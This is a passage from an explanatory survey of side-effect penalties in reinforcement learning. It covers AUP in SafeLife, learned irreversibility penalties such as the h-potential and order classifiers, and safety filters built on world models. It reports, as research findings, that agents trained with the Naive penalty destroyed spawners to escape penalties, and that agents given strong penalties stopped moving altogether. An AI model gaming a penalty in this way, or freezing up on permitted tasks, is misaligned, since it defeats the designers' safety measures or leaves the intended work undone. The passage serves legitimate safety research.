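AUP_proj replaces the autoencoder with a random projection. It multiplies each pixel of the reduced screen by a random weight between 0 and 1 and uses the sum as the auxiliary reward. Every pixel contributes, so a green block that disappears will almost certainly change the sum, whereas an autoencoder may have learned not to encode it. But the weights are unrelated to how the game's patterns behave, which may make the Q-values harder to learn. Comparing the two agents indicates what the autoencoder adds over a crude summary of the same pixels.

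The comparison is not perfectly even, because AUP_proj kept λ at 0.001 while AUP raised it to 0.1. A sum over many pixels is probably much larger than the autoencoder's code, which would explain the smaller weight, but the two penalties may still have differed in strength.

Naive uses no encoder and no Q-values. It penalizes the agent for each cell that changes from its starting value and cancels the penalty if the cell changes back. On boards where nothing moves by itself, this is close to penalizing the side-effect score directly, so Naive is a demanding standard for a learned penalty. On boards with spawners, it also penalizes the agent for new yellow cells it did not cause. Wainwright and Eckersley found that agents trained with Naive destroyed the spawners to stop these penalties.

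None of the five agents had a penalty based on features learned from the task reward. The experiment can therefore show whether a code learned without reward is enough to reduce damage to green cells and whether it works better than random sums of pixels, but not whether a reward-trained code would have done worse.

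## What the SafeLife penalty caught and missed

The AUP agents that Turner and colleagues trained in 2020 did less damage to green cells than PPO, the agent with no penalty, on all four SafeLife tasks. The reduction ranged from a quarter to nearly three quarters, depending on the task. The table compares the agents at the end of training, after six million steps on append-still and five million on the other tasks.

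| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward | Random projection (AUP_proj) | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | above PPO's, though DQN eventually passed it | side effects like DQN's, reward like Naive's | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same as PPO's | no better than PPO | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
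| append-still | 63% | below PPO's and DQN's | slightly worse than AUP on both | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's | 52% of PPO's side effects, reward like AUP's | usually no reward at all |

Even on its best task, AUP left more than a quarter of PPO's damage in place.

Turner and colleagues report the random projection's result on append-spawn inconsistently. They first write that it did "extremely poorly", then a few lines later that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects. Their discussion repeats the favourable result, so "extremely poorly" is probably a mistake.

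The penalty was also absent for the first 1.1 million steps of a five-million-step run, or 22%, while the agent explored at random and then learned the auxiliary goal. This is harmless in a game, but a robot that learned this way in a real house could break a lot before its penalty began.

### Shorter episodes and gentler play

An agent can lower its side-effect score by finishing sooner, because it has less time to break things. On append-spawn, AUP's episodes lasted 67% as long as PPO's, and its side effects were 39% of PPO's. AUP therefore also did less damage per step, about 58% as much as PPO (0.39 / 0.67).

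Episodes on append-still averaged about 780 steps for AUP and 472 for PPO, so AUP's damage per step was about 0.63 × 472 / 780, or 38% of PPO's. By this measure AUP was gentler on append-still than on append-spawn, although the table suggests the opposite. The calculation is rough, because it divides one average by another and damage in SafeLife can spread after the agent has moved on. But it suggests that the AUP agent on append-still was careful and slow, and collected less reward as a result. SafeLife stops an episode after 1,000 steps, so an average of 780 probably includes many episodes in which the agent never reached the exit.

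Learning the task also makes an agent somewhat safer, even without a penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley found in 2019 that side effects fell by 30–50% early in PPO training, as the agent learned to concentrate on its goals. Later gains in efficiency did not reduce side effects further.

### How firm the percentages are

Each AUP percentage averages 18 training runs, but these runs cover only four sets of eight levels. Turner and colleagues reported a lot of variance between the sets and said it was an open question how often an unlucky set makes AUP do relatively worse. With four sets, one unlucky set accounts for about a quarter of the average.

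Turner and colleagues also estimated AUP's side effects on append-still-easy in a separate sweep over settings. They trained AUP with its default settings on three sets of levels, with five runs on each, and averaged the results over the last 100 episodes. AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects and earned 98% of PPO's reward. In the main comparison, it had 27.8% of PPO's side effects on the same kind of level. Both results favour AUP, but they differ by nearly a factor of two, so the 27.8% is not a precise measure of what the method achieves.

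AUP's side effects on append-spawn also changed, from 46% of PPO's in the version Turner and colleagues submitted for review, which used fewer runs, to 39%. One reviewer noted that several agents' curves overlapped heavily and questioned how much the differences would matter in practice. The team replied that halving the score means disturbing about half as many green cells.

Another reviewer asked whether an agent might overfit its single auxiliary goal and do more damage if training continued. The team extended three runs from 5 million to 15 million steps. AUP's side-effect score fell by 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% on append-spawn. This is mostly reassuring about longer training, but the agents played only their training levels, so it doesn't show how the penalty would work on unfamiliar boards.

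### Why removing red cells was harder

Turner and colleagues were puzzled that AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks like the easier task. They offered no explanation.

One possible explanation is what earns the reward. In a prune task, the agent earns points by destroying red cells and does damage by destroying green ones, which are often interwoven with the red cells or next to them. An encoder that works from brightness may record the loss of either color in much the same way, so the penalty would apply to both. With a low λ, the reward for destroying red cells would outweigh the penalty, and the agent would destroy some green cells too. With a high λ, it would stop removing red cells as well. In an append task, the agent earns points by creating cells, so it can avoid destroying things without giving up its reward.

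Researchers could test this by training the encoder on full-colour screens. If the explanation is right, AUP should then improve more on prune-still-easy than on the append tasks.

### Whether the learned features deserve the credit

The random projection is the experiment's closest equivalent to a control for the autoencoder, because it uses the same reduced screens but learns nothing from them. The autoencoder had a clear advantage on append-still-easy. On prune-still-easy, it cut a quarter of the side effects while the projection cut none. It was only slightly ahead on append-still. On append-spawn, the autoencoder left 39% of PPO's side effects and the projection left 52%.

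The autoencoder's lead was largest on append-still-easy, the task on which Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings, and smaller on two of the three other tasks. The two agents also used different values of λ, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Although the projection is random, its output is close to half the screen's total brightness, because its weights lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. If some damage darkens 16 pixels by δ each, the weighted sum falls by about 8δ, with a typical deviation of only 1.2δ. An agent that preserves its ability to control this sum therefore has some reason to avoid losing living cells of any colour, even though it was never taught to recognise cells.

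Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP works, to varying extents, for a wide range of uninformative goals. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers what the agent can achieve under many reward functions, so a penalty based on almost any one of them will detect the damage. This would also explain why one auxiliary goal was enough in SafeLife, while a small gridworld needed about five. If they are right, the autoencoder helps mainly by providing a goal that a Q-network can learn, and the particular features it encodes matter less.

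Naive works from the actual board, so it misses no changed cell. It did less damage than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, as one would expect if the autoencoder's single number doesn't reflect some of the damage. But Naive also earned less reward, and an AUP agent with a larger λ might likewise have done less damage and earned less reward. A fair comparison would run both penalties at several strengths and compare side effects at equal reward. The published results for Naive use one strength, which Wainwright and Eckersley had picked as a good compromise between performance and safety, although they still called its safety quite poor.

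Recording every change is a handicap when the board changes by itself. On append-spawn, Naive agents wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, while AUP agents earned more than PPO. AUP avoids this problem by comparing each action with the no-op at every step. The random projection uses the same comparison, which may be why it did so well on append-spawn.

### The penalty as a guide to learning

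AUP's higher reward on two tasks is surprising because a penalty normally reduces an agent's task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also act as reward shaping, extra reward that helps an agent learn its task faster. Designers usually need to know the task to write such a reward, but this auxiliary goal came from an autoencoder trained on random play.

The timing on append-still-easy supports them. PPO took about 2 million steps to reach its final level of reward. AUP began learning the task at step 1.1 million and matched PPO by step 2.5 million, after only 1.4 million steps of task training. It passed PPO by step 2.8 million. When AUP caught up, λ had risen to about 0.037, so the penalty was already at more than a third of its final strength.

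The shaping could work by protecting the agent's own patterns. An agent on an append task loses points when a finished pattern breaks up, and a clumsy agent will often break its own. A penalty on changes that are hard to reverse would discourage this as well. But the effect isn't general, since AUP only matched PPO on prune-still-easy and earned less on append-still. The explanation also applies only to imperfect agents, because adding a penalty could not raise the reward of an agent that already earned the highest possible amount.

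If shaping explains much of the result, the green cells may have survived because the agent became less destructive overall, even if the code didn't register them in particular. To test this, researchers could erase the green cells from the screens before the autoencoder and its Q-network receive them, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Any remaining reduction in side effects could not come from features that represent green cells. Turner and colleagues left open the extent of the shaping.

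### The comparison with reward-trained features

None of the five agents used an encoder that had learned from the task reward, so the study cannot show that learning without reward caused AUP's success. The closest test arose from the review of Turner and colleagues' paper, where a reviewer asked whether the task reward itself would work as the auxiliary goal.

An agent penalized for changes in its attainable task reward earned about as much reward as PPO and did about as much damage. Those changes did not correlate with side effects. These results fit Turner's expectation that such a penalty would do badly in SafeLife.

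The result also limits the idea that destroying patterns lowers attainable value under most reward functions, since the task reward did not detect the damage. An uninformative goal can protect green cells because its value depends on the whole screen, including those cells. A goal that ignores green cells doesn't protect them, even if the designer chose it carefully.

But a reward-trained encoder may still register some damage, both because it is imperfect, as with the vase, and because green cells matter to the task when they block the agent's way. A random goal defined on the encoder's output could then penalize some damage that the task reward ignores. It is still unknown how much damage such a goal would penalize.

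The missing experiment would not be difficult to set up. PPO's network has hidden layers that learned from the task reward alone. Researchers could freeze one, define an auxiliary goal on its outputs, train a Q-network for a million steps and run the rest of the AUP procedure unchanged. They would need to use the same number of features as the autoencoder, rescale the two goals so the penalties are equally strong, and give both encoders the same input, either reduced screens or exact cell types.

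A more direct test, which would not require training another agent, would be to compute the penalty for many recorded actions and check how well it predicts the eventual damage to green cells. The reviewer had asked a similar question, whether the penalty could measure side effects during training. The team's answer about the task reward suggests they had looked at such a correlation for that goal, but the paper does not report one for the autoencoder.

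### Larger codes, more levels and stronger penalties

If a better record of the screen makes a better penalty, a code with more numbers should help. Turner and colleagues tested this on append-still-easy with codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. They tried each size with 8, 16 or 32 training levels, and with a new level for every episode. When the code had several numbers, the auxiliary goal was a weighted sum of them, with random weights between 0 and 1.

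For most numbers of levels, larger codes came with more side effects. Adding levels also tended to raise the side-effect score, but even the worst AUP setting did less damage than PPO at every number of levels. The main exception was a code of 16 numbers with unlimited levels, which showed potential to cut side effects substantially without lowering reward. Each of those episodes used a new level, so this is also the closest the study comes to a test on unfamiliar boards.

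When the code had one number, reward fell as the number of levels grew. In the submitted paper, Turner and colleagues attributed this to PPO generalizing poorly. A reviewer questioned this explanation because PPO without a penalty did not get noticeably worse with more levels. In the published version, they suggested that a single number cannot properly encode so many levels, which would leave the auxiliary goal noisy and hard to learn. The good result for 16 numbers with unlimited levels fits this explanation.

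It doesn't explain why larger codes usually did worse. One possibility is that the extra numbers track walls, the agent's position or other details that have little to do with damage. A weighted sum would then mix the few useful numbers with many unhelpful ones.

The other explanation is that the features are fine but the Q-values are not. Turner and colleagues found that agents learned the auxiliary goals more slowly when the code was larger, and every Q-network had the same million steps. A badly trained network can hide damage that the code records. Suppose that breaking a pattern changes the true Q-value by 0.32, the amount in the earlier example of a permanent shift of 0.01. With perfect estimates, the damage adds 0.32 to the penalty before multiplication by λ. Now suppose that the estimated difference between acting and doing nothing is off by a random error with a standard deviation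 of 1. The penalty takes the absolute value, so it averages

- 0.80 for a harmless action
- 0.84 for the damaging one

The damage now adds only 0.04, an eighth of what it should, and the agent pays a large penalty for acting at all.

A reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues argued that these results cannot separate the two explanations, because enlarging the code also makes the Q-values worse. The objection holds for the published sweep. An experiment could separate them by training the Q-networks for larger codes until they stop improving, or by estimating the Q-values from many simulated games. If larger codes still protected fewer green cells, the features would be the cause.

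Changing the size of the code in the sweep also changed the strength of the penalty. If the code's numbers are all in use, vary independently and have a spread of about 1 each, a randomly weighted sum of Z of them has a typical spread of √(Z/3), which is 1.2 for 4 numbers, 2.3 for 16 and 4.6 for 64. The same λ could therefore make the penalty several times as strong with a large code as with a small one, although an autoencoder often leaves some of its numbers unused. A stronger penalty should reduce damage if the Q-values are accurate, but it also magnifies their errors.

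### Several auxiliary goals and higher λ

In the early gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4 and 8 goals and found that adding more did not help. They were surprised that AUP did poorly with more than two.

The set-up may explain part of this. The SafeLife sweep changed the number of goals while keeping the code at its default size of one number. As the paper describes it, the auxiliary reward is then the encoder's output. Unless a new encoder was trained for each goal, which the paper doesn't mention, eight goals would be eight copies of the same goal with separately trained Q-networks. Even random weights would only multiply the same number by different factors. The gridworld goals, by contrast, did differ from one another. If the SafeLife goals were copies, the sweep can't show whether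 a more varied set would catch damage that one goal misses. Much of the difference between the settings would also be noise from training, which is a reason for caution about the other parts of the sweep too.

The last part of the sweep raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more conservative at 0.5 and eventually stopped moving at higher values.

Errors in the Q-values help explain why. The no-op never incurs a penalty, because the formula compares it with itself. Every other action incurs one whenever its estimated Q-value differs from the no-op's, even if the difference is only an estimation error. An erroneous difference of 0.6 reduces the agent's reward by 0.06 points at a λ of 0.1, but by 3 points at a λ of 5, which is as much as the agent earns for filling a goal square. Standing still then becomes the best policy even on a board where the agent could do its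 task without harming anything.

A reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues found the submitted version of this sweep suspicious because a stronger penalty sometimes went with more side effects, and the default setting's score was near 0, which didn't match the main comparison. The team replied that the sweep had plotted only the last episode, while the main figure used a rolling average. The published sweep averages 100 episodes, but its results still don't closely match the main comparison, as the two estimates for append-still-easy show.

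### A small change that matters a great deal

At the end of 2020, a reader of Turner's online post about the paper objected that the autoencoder would probably miss a very small change, so the Q-values would hardly move and the penalty would be tiny. This objection applies to any compressed code. The reader's example was a world with a great many people, where one person's death changes little in the overall picture but still matters enormously.

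Turner replied that he did not understand what the autoencoder was doing well enough to predict how it would handle such a case. By default, he expected smaller changes in what the agent can achieve to be harder to detect. He expected distance to be a bigger problem, because if a robot that moves around freely has a large effect on something a mile away, that effect may not show up in any of its auxiliary values.

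The earlier estimates for SafeLife show how the reader's problem could arise even with a code that represents the right thing. Suppose the code records how many of 100 identical patterns survive and shifts by 0.01 for each one lost. At the final λ, the penalty for breaking one pattern is about 0.032, while collecting a three-point reward one step later reduces the agent's return by 0.09. The agent will therefore break a pattern whenever doing so saves a step, and will do so again at the next opportunity. The penalty would stop it only if saving one step required breaking three patterns. Raising λ would protect the single pattern, but it would also increase the penalty for every ordinary change of the same size in the code.

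SafeLife's results can't show how serious this is, because the side-effect score weights every green cell equally. A reduction to 39% may mean that the agent spared most patterns of every kind, or that it spared large, conspicuous ones and kept destroying small ones. The published averages don't distinguish these cases, but a breakdown by size and position would, and it would better show which damage the code misses.

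The game also doesn't test Turner's worry about distance. The agent observes a 25 by 25 window centred on itself, which covers about 92% of the 26 by 26 board used in SafeLife's benchmark. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried AUP in settings where the agent observes only part of its surroundings.

Another reader suggested letting the world run for a while after each action, with the agent doing nothing, and then comparing the codes. This could catch a small disturbance that later grows, but not a small change that stays small, like the death in the first reader's example.

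A reader also proposed setting the discount factor for the auxiliary goal to zero, so that only immediate reward would count. Turner pointed out that the penalty would then vanish, because the auxiliary reward depends on the present state and is the same whichever action the agent takes. The reader then proposed comparing the codes of the next states directly, without a Q-network, but wondered whether this would fail in SafeLife, where damage takes time to unfold. The comparison would still be a useful control. If it worked nearly as well as AUP, more of AUP's success would be due to the learned features and less to the estimates of future value.

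SafeLife's navigation levels can test whether an agent distinguishes immediate from lasting damage. The agent has to cross either fragile green patterns or chaotic yellow ones that soon grow back. Wainwright and Eckersley designed these levels because crossing either kind has similar immediate effects, and the agent has to look ahead to tell that only the damage to the green patterns is permanent. An AUP agent should prefer the yellow patterns if its Q-values are accurate, but Turner and colleagues left these levels to future work.

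### Replications and later work

No independent replication of the SafeLife comparison appears to have been published, including through the ML Reproducibility Challenge. Turner's May 2022 dissertation includes the comparison with the same figures. In *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, the developer udeepam adapted the method to Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games, and released the code without reporting results.

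In a later SafeLife study, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (October 2020) trained a "virtual safe agent" whose only reward came from SafeLife's own step-by-step measure of side effects. A second agent then learned the task, with a penalty when its action probabilities differed greatly from the safe agent's. They tested the agents on 100 levels not used in training, in append and prune tasks with and without moving patterns.

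Miret and colleagues found that a safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks without further training, with results competitive with those of a direct penalty on side effects. This shows that some knowledge of how to avoid damage carries over to new boards and new tasks, which the main AUP comparison did not test. But the safe agent learned from a signal that the game supplied, so the study doesn't show whether features learned without such a signal would have registered the damage. The study also didn't compare the safe agent with AUP. The scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test levels to pick the best version of each agent during training.

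In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined how side effects change as agents get more training. They trained PPO and DQN agents without an impact penalty for 5, 10 and 30 million steps on append-still levels of 13 difficulty types, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes per type. Damage did not always rise or fall steadily with other measures of the agents' behaviour, and it depended on how capable the agent was relative to the board's size and complexity. A result given as a percentage of PPO's side effects after five or six million steps is therefore specific to that amount of training, because the unpenalized agent may become more or less destructive later.

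Burden and colleagues also point out a quirk in SafeLife's damage score. They divide the score by the number of green cells that would have been there without the agent, so destroying all of them gives a score of 1. An agent that causes many new green cells to grow can score above 1 and appear worse than one that destroyed everything. A lower score for AUP could therefore come from less unwanted growth as well as less destruction.

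Weights & Biases' *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning* announced a public benchmark for SafeLife 1.2 on which later methods could compete. It measures task performance and side effects on a fixed set of 100 puzzles. The AUP percentages can't be compared directly with scores on those puzzles because they come from small sets of training levels.

In a 2021 interview with Filan, Turner still saw it as a strength of AUP that one uninformative goal had been enough in a fairly large environment. But he had become less hopeful about impact penalties as a safeguard for very capable AI. Even with a reliable penalty, he expected competing developers to keep weakening it to get more out of their systems, until one developer weakened it too much.

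## Penalties from learned irreversibility instead of attainable utility

A broken vase barely changes what a robot can do later, so a penalty on attainable utility can miss it. But in a long recording of a house, vases go from whole to broken and never back. A network can learn this order from observations, without a task reward or auxiliary goals, and a designer can then penalize the agent for changes that only go one way. Penalties of this kind appear in two early papers, from 2019 and 2021.

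### A number that rises when things break

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) train a network to give each state *s* a single number, h(s), that tends to rise as time passes. They call it the h-potential. The training data come from an agent that acts at random, and the network learns the h that maximizes

average of [h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] − μ × average of [h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)]²

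The first part favors an h that rises from one step to the next. On its own it would push h towards infinity, so the second part, the regularizer, penalizes every change in h, up or down. The weight μ sets the balance between the two parts.

To see what h learns, take a change that switches the world between two states, and let α be the share of recorded switches that go forward. If a forward switch raises h by Δ, a backward switch lowers it by Δ. These switches contribute (2α − 1)Δ − μΔ² to the objective, which is largest when

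Δ = (2α − 1) / (2μ)

A change that never reverses (α = 1) raises h by 1/(2μ), while one that happens equally often in both directions (α = 0.5) leaves h unchanged.

Rahaman and colleagues turn a rise in h into a penalty by replacing the reward at each step with

r − β × max(h(sₜ) − h(sₜ₋₁), 0)

where r is the task reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. A fall in h earns nothing. The formula has no no-op in it, so nobody has to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In *ICLR Rebuttals*, the team's replies to its reviewers, they present this as a difference from relative reachability, which needs a model of the environment to make that comparison.

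### The vase experiment

Rahaman and colleagues tested the penalty in a 7-by-7 grid where each square holds a vase with probability 1/2. A vase disappears when the agent steps onto it, and the agent carries on unharmed. They trained h on 4,096 random trajectories of 128 steps each. Along new trajectories, h stayed flat while the agent moved around, but jumped by a similar amount each time the agent broke a vase, so h had in effect learned to count broken vases.

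They then trained an agent to reach a goal square within 30 steps. It earned 1 point for each step towards the goal and lost 1 for each step away. It also lost 0.1 per step, and 10 if it ran out of time. The penalized agent lost another 4 points whenever h rose by at least 5,000. (The numbers are large because this experiment kept h in check by limiting the size of the network's weights instead of using the squared term.)

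The penalized agent broke fewer vases than an agent without the penalty, but it also reached the goal less often. Rahaman and colleagues show both results only as curves over training, so there is no percentage to compare with the SafeLife results. They call the trade-off expected and note that they didn't ensure a route without vases. Some of the failures probably also reflect incomplete learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that runs out of time loses about 10 points in total, while one that breaks two vases loses at most 8, so an agent that had learned this reward perfectly would break a vase or two to get through.

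The experiment favours the method in two ways. The network received the vases as a separate 7-by-7 map, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. It also had plenty of examples of breakage, because a random agent breaks many vases in a room half full of them.

Rahaman and colleagues also gave the network a clock, a second map whose squares all held the time step divided by 128. This made h rise by a roughly constant amount at every step, whatever the agent did, though the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. Random flicker did much less harm than the clock because it has no direction in time.

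The formula suggests that the squared regulariser could make the clock problem worse. With that regulariser, the best possible h rises by exactly 1/(2μ) at every step. The network can produce such an h from a clock alone, so representing the vases would not improve h.

### Predicting which observation came first

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) replaces the potential with a classifier. The classifier takes two shuffled observations from the same stretch of a recording and outputs the probability that one came before the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true order, which is known from the recording's timestamps. The two observations must lie within a fixed time window, because observations far apart tend to be either trivial or impossible to order.

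Suppose an action takes the agent from state A to state B, and the agent later returns to A with probability p. In the simplest case, each such episode adds one pair in which A comes first and, with probability p, one in which B comes first. A well-trained classifier therefore gives the order "A before B" a probability of

1 / (1 + p)

The share of pairs in the original order equals 1 if the agent never returns and 0.5 if it always does. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, in general, the reversed order makes up at least p/2 of the pairs, where p is the probability that the agent returns. So if the reversed order almost never occurs, the agent almost never returns. In *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the method, Ferret (2021) compares a glass that falls from a table and shatters with a rubber ball that bounces back up.

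The bound applies only to the recorded behaviour. A change may look permanent because the agent never tried to reverse it, or because reversing it takes skill. Ferret shows a Sokoban position where undoing one push of a box takes 17 actions. An agent choosing among four moves at random would produce that exact sequence about once in 17 billion attempts (4¹⁷). Other sequences might also work, but the recording would still contain almost no examples of reversal for the classifier.

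Grinsztajn and colleagues use the classifier in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward when the predicted order is nearly certain, so the agent can still take an irreversible action if the reward outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-aware control uses a filter that rejects such actions, and the agent picks again until it finds one that passes. The filter has to evaluate an action before the agent takes it, so a second network learns to predict the classifier's output from the current observation and the proposed action.

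### A vase and a chair

Suppose a recording contains many episodes in the same room, each starting with the vase whole and both chairs under the table. The agent sometimes breaks the vase, and nobody mends it. After moving the first chair, the agent always pushes it back under the table, but it pushes the second chair back only half the time. For simplicity, both methods train on the observations just before and after each change, and μ is 0.5.

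| Change | Share of switches in this direction | Classifier's probability for this order | Rise in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase breaks | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First chair moves out | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second chair moves out | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Both methods distinguish the vase from the first chair. The second chair is harder to distinguish from the vase because the agent's habits make a harmless change look partly permanent. Under the plain potential penalty, the penalty for moving this chair would be a third of that for breaking the vase. Rahaman and colleagues' cut-off at 5,000 removes such small penalties.

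The classifier's filter also uses a chosen threshold, and blocks an action if the reversed order has a predicted probability below it. For moving the second chair, this probability is 0.33, so the filter allows the move at a threshold of 0.2 but blocks it at 0.4. The filter protects the vase at both thresholds.

### Grass and Sokoban

Grinsztajn and colleagues built a small environment called Turf to test for side effects. The agent has to reach a goal across a lawn, either by walking on the grass or by taking a longer stone path. Stepping on the grass turns it brown permanently but does not affect the reward. An agent trained with PPO alone tended to take the shorter route and spoiled some of the grass. When the penalty for irreversible transitions was added, the agent kept to the path and spoiled none.

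They also tried the filter on this task, first training the classifier on recordings of a random agent and then blocking actions below a threshold of 0.2. The PPO agent learned to reach the goal without ever stepping on the grass during training. However, the random agent had already trampled the lawn, so the filter only moved the damage to an earlier stage.

Only the Turf part of the paper addresses task-irrelevant damage. It is an easy case because every spoiled square changes colour and a random walker spoils many of them.

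In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning agent, with and without the penalty on 1,000 levels. The penalized agent got stuck less often, scored higher and solved virtually all the levels. A stuck box usually makes the level impossible to finish, so the task reward already discourages it. The result shows that the classifier recognises irreversible moves in a fairly demanding game, but not that the penalty protects things the task reward doesn't cover.

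Only about 1% of Sokoban actions are irreversible, which makes them hard to detect. Suppose a classifier caught all of them but also flagged 5% of the reversible ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it would flag 10 correctly and about 50 by mistake, so more than four in five penalties would fall on reversible actions.

### What order prediction trains a network to represent

SafeLife's autoencoder gave small objects little weight because its loss summed errors over pixels. In order prediction, a small object can matter as much as a large one. If two pictures differ only in whether the vase is whole or broken, a classifier that ignores the vase can only output 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. One that represents the vase can bring the loss close to 0. The gain is the same whether the vase fills half the picture or a few pixels, as long as the network can resolve it.

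The potential h has a similar property, since the best rise for a one-way change is 1/(2μ) regardless of how large the change is on screen. This partly answers the objection that a compressed code will barely reflect one small change in a large world, because one death in a large population would raise h as much as any other permanent change. However, the death would raise h no more than a broken vase does, and Grinsztajn and colleagues' penalty is also the same for every irreversible action.

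Order prediction gives little weight to rare events. If 1% of the training pairs span a breakage and nothing else reveals their order, representing the vase lowers the average loss by at most 0.007. At one pair in 10,000, the gain is at most 0.00007, and the classifier may never learn to represent the vase. Other clues can remove the gain. If a wall clock is in view, the classifier can infer the order from the time shown without representing the vase, and it would then also treat every action as irreversible.

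Order prediction doesn't train a network to represent things that change equally often in both directions, such as the first chair. This may be an advantage, because a penalty on every visible detail tends to paralyse the agent. The inner layers of an order classifier could replace the autoencoder as the encoder for AUP. Neither paper tries this or compares its penalty with AUP, which appeared at about the same time as the h-potential. One of Rahaman's reviewers asked for a comparison with relative reachability, and the team promised to look into it, but the 2019 paper doesn't include one.

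### Where irreversibility and harm come apart

Both methods can recognise only the kinds of damage that their data contain. If a random agent never reaches the top shelf, the network has no example of a vase falling from it, and its output for such a fall could be almost anything. In their replies to reviewers, Rahaman and colleagues call gathering data with a non-random policy "perhaps the most important issue we do not address". Grinsztajn and colleagues criticise the 2019 method for relying on random behaviour, which may never reach the interesting parts of a larger environment. Their classifier can train alongside the agent and learn from the states it visits.

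With this solution, the classifier can overfit to the agent's habits. If the agent always tidies the kitchen before the hall, the classifier may mistake that order for a physical constraint. Skilled behaviour can even reverse the direction of h. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery. In recordings of this person at work, broken pots become whole, so h would rise when a pot is mended and fall when one breaks. Rahaman and colleagues used random actions partly to avoid this problem, because random actions are very unlikely to mend a pot.

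Natural decay causes a different error. In another of Rahaman and colleagues' experiments, each plant in a 7-by-7 field of tomatoes loses 2% of its maximum moisture at every step unless the agent waters it. A plant that dries out completely dies and can't be revived. The value of h rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one. Rahaman and colleagues used h to reward watering, which worked well. As an impact penalty, though, h would penalize a robot with some other job at every step the field dries, even if the robot stood still.

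The robot could lower its penalty by watering the plants, which the farmer might welcome, but the same penalty would also give it a reason to blow out a candle. AUP largely avoids this problem by comparing each action with a no-op. Rahaman and colleagues could subtract the rise in h that would follow a no-op, but they would then have to predict the effects of inaction, which their method was meant to make unnecessary.

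Some serious harm is reversible, and an irreversibility penalty can miss it. For example, a robot might lock a resident out of the house on a winter night and unlock the door in the morning. In the recordings, the door goes from unlocked to locked about as often as it goes back, so the classifier outputs 0.5 and h doesn't change. A better encoder would not help, because the network has correctly learned that people can unlock doors. AUP has a related weakness, since its penalty is small for anything the agent can quickly undo.

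Many irreversible acts are harmless or necessary, such as slicing bread or opening a letter. Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible action, for example because a target lies next to a wall. The penalized agent solved nearly all the levels, so it evidently learned to act irreversibly when a level required it, despite the penalty. A strict filter would have made such levels impossible. Ferret recommends the filter for tasks where irreversible side effects are too risky to allow, and the penalty for tasks where the agent should usually avoid them.

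### Later work on reversibility

Later researchers have mostly used reversibility to keep agents from getting stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains its own classifier to check whether the agent has entered an irreversible state, so that the agent can request an intervention. Grinsztajn and colleagues' penalty is one of the methods it compares.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of which state comes first with a rollback operator that returns the agent to an earlier state after a bad move. Compared with ordinary Q-learning in two benchmark environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99% and raised total reward by roughly 55–66%. The rollback accounts for most of the improvement, and the order estimate did harm when used without it. A simulator can supply a rollback, but nothing equivalent exists for a broken vase, and the paper leaves real-world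 counterparts to future work.

The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (September 2026) tests agents in environments that are made progressively less reversible. It covers methods that learn to recover without outside help, methods with safety constraints, and the rollback method from *Learning to Undo*. As reversibility fell, all of these methods increasingly ended up in a trap they couldn't leave, while agents that the experimenters reset after each episode kept learning. The benchmark pairs each map with a reversible version that has the same layout and rewards, which points to irreversibility as the cause. However, a trapped agent can no longer earn reward, so the benchmark measures damage to the agent's own future reward rather than damage that the task ignores.

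## Robot world models that fail to represent heat and hidden contents

When an impact penalty misses damage, either the learned features lack the necessary information or the penalty fails to use it. Experiments with robot safety filters help tell these cases apart. A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it with a safer one if the action would probably lead to harm. The filter learns what counts as harm from labels that mark recorded observations as safe or unsafe, whereas an impact penalty has no such labels.

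Many recent filters work from the code of a world model. If a good classifier with plenty of labels can't recognise a harm from the code, a penalty computed only from that code can't recognise it either, because no number computed from the code carries more information about the harm than the code does. (A penalty whose Q-network reads the full game state, as SafeLife's may have done, escapes this limit.)

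A penalty may miss a harm even when a classifier can detect it from the same features. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car, without failure labels. A user then supplied a picture of the car in a place it should avoid, and a safety filter had to keep the car at least half a metre from that place. When the filter compared the model's raw codes for the two images, it passed about 48% of the unsafe states as safe. Comparing the outputs of a small network trained on the same codes, with the car's true positions as labels, reduced that share to about 8%. The codes contained the car's position, but the raw distance between them didn't reflect it well. A penalty on raw changes in a code could miss harm for the same reason.

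### How a filter uses a world model

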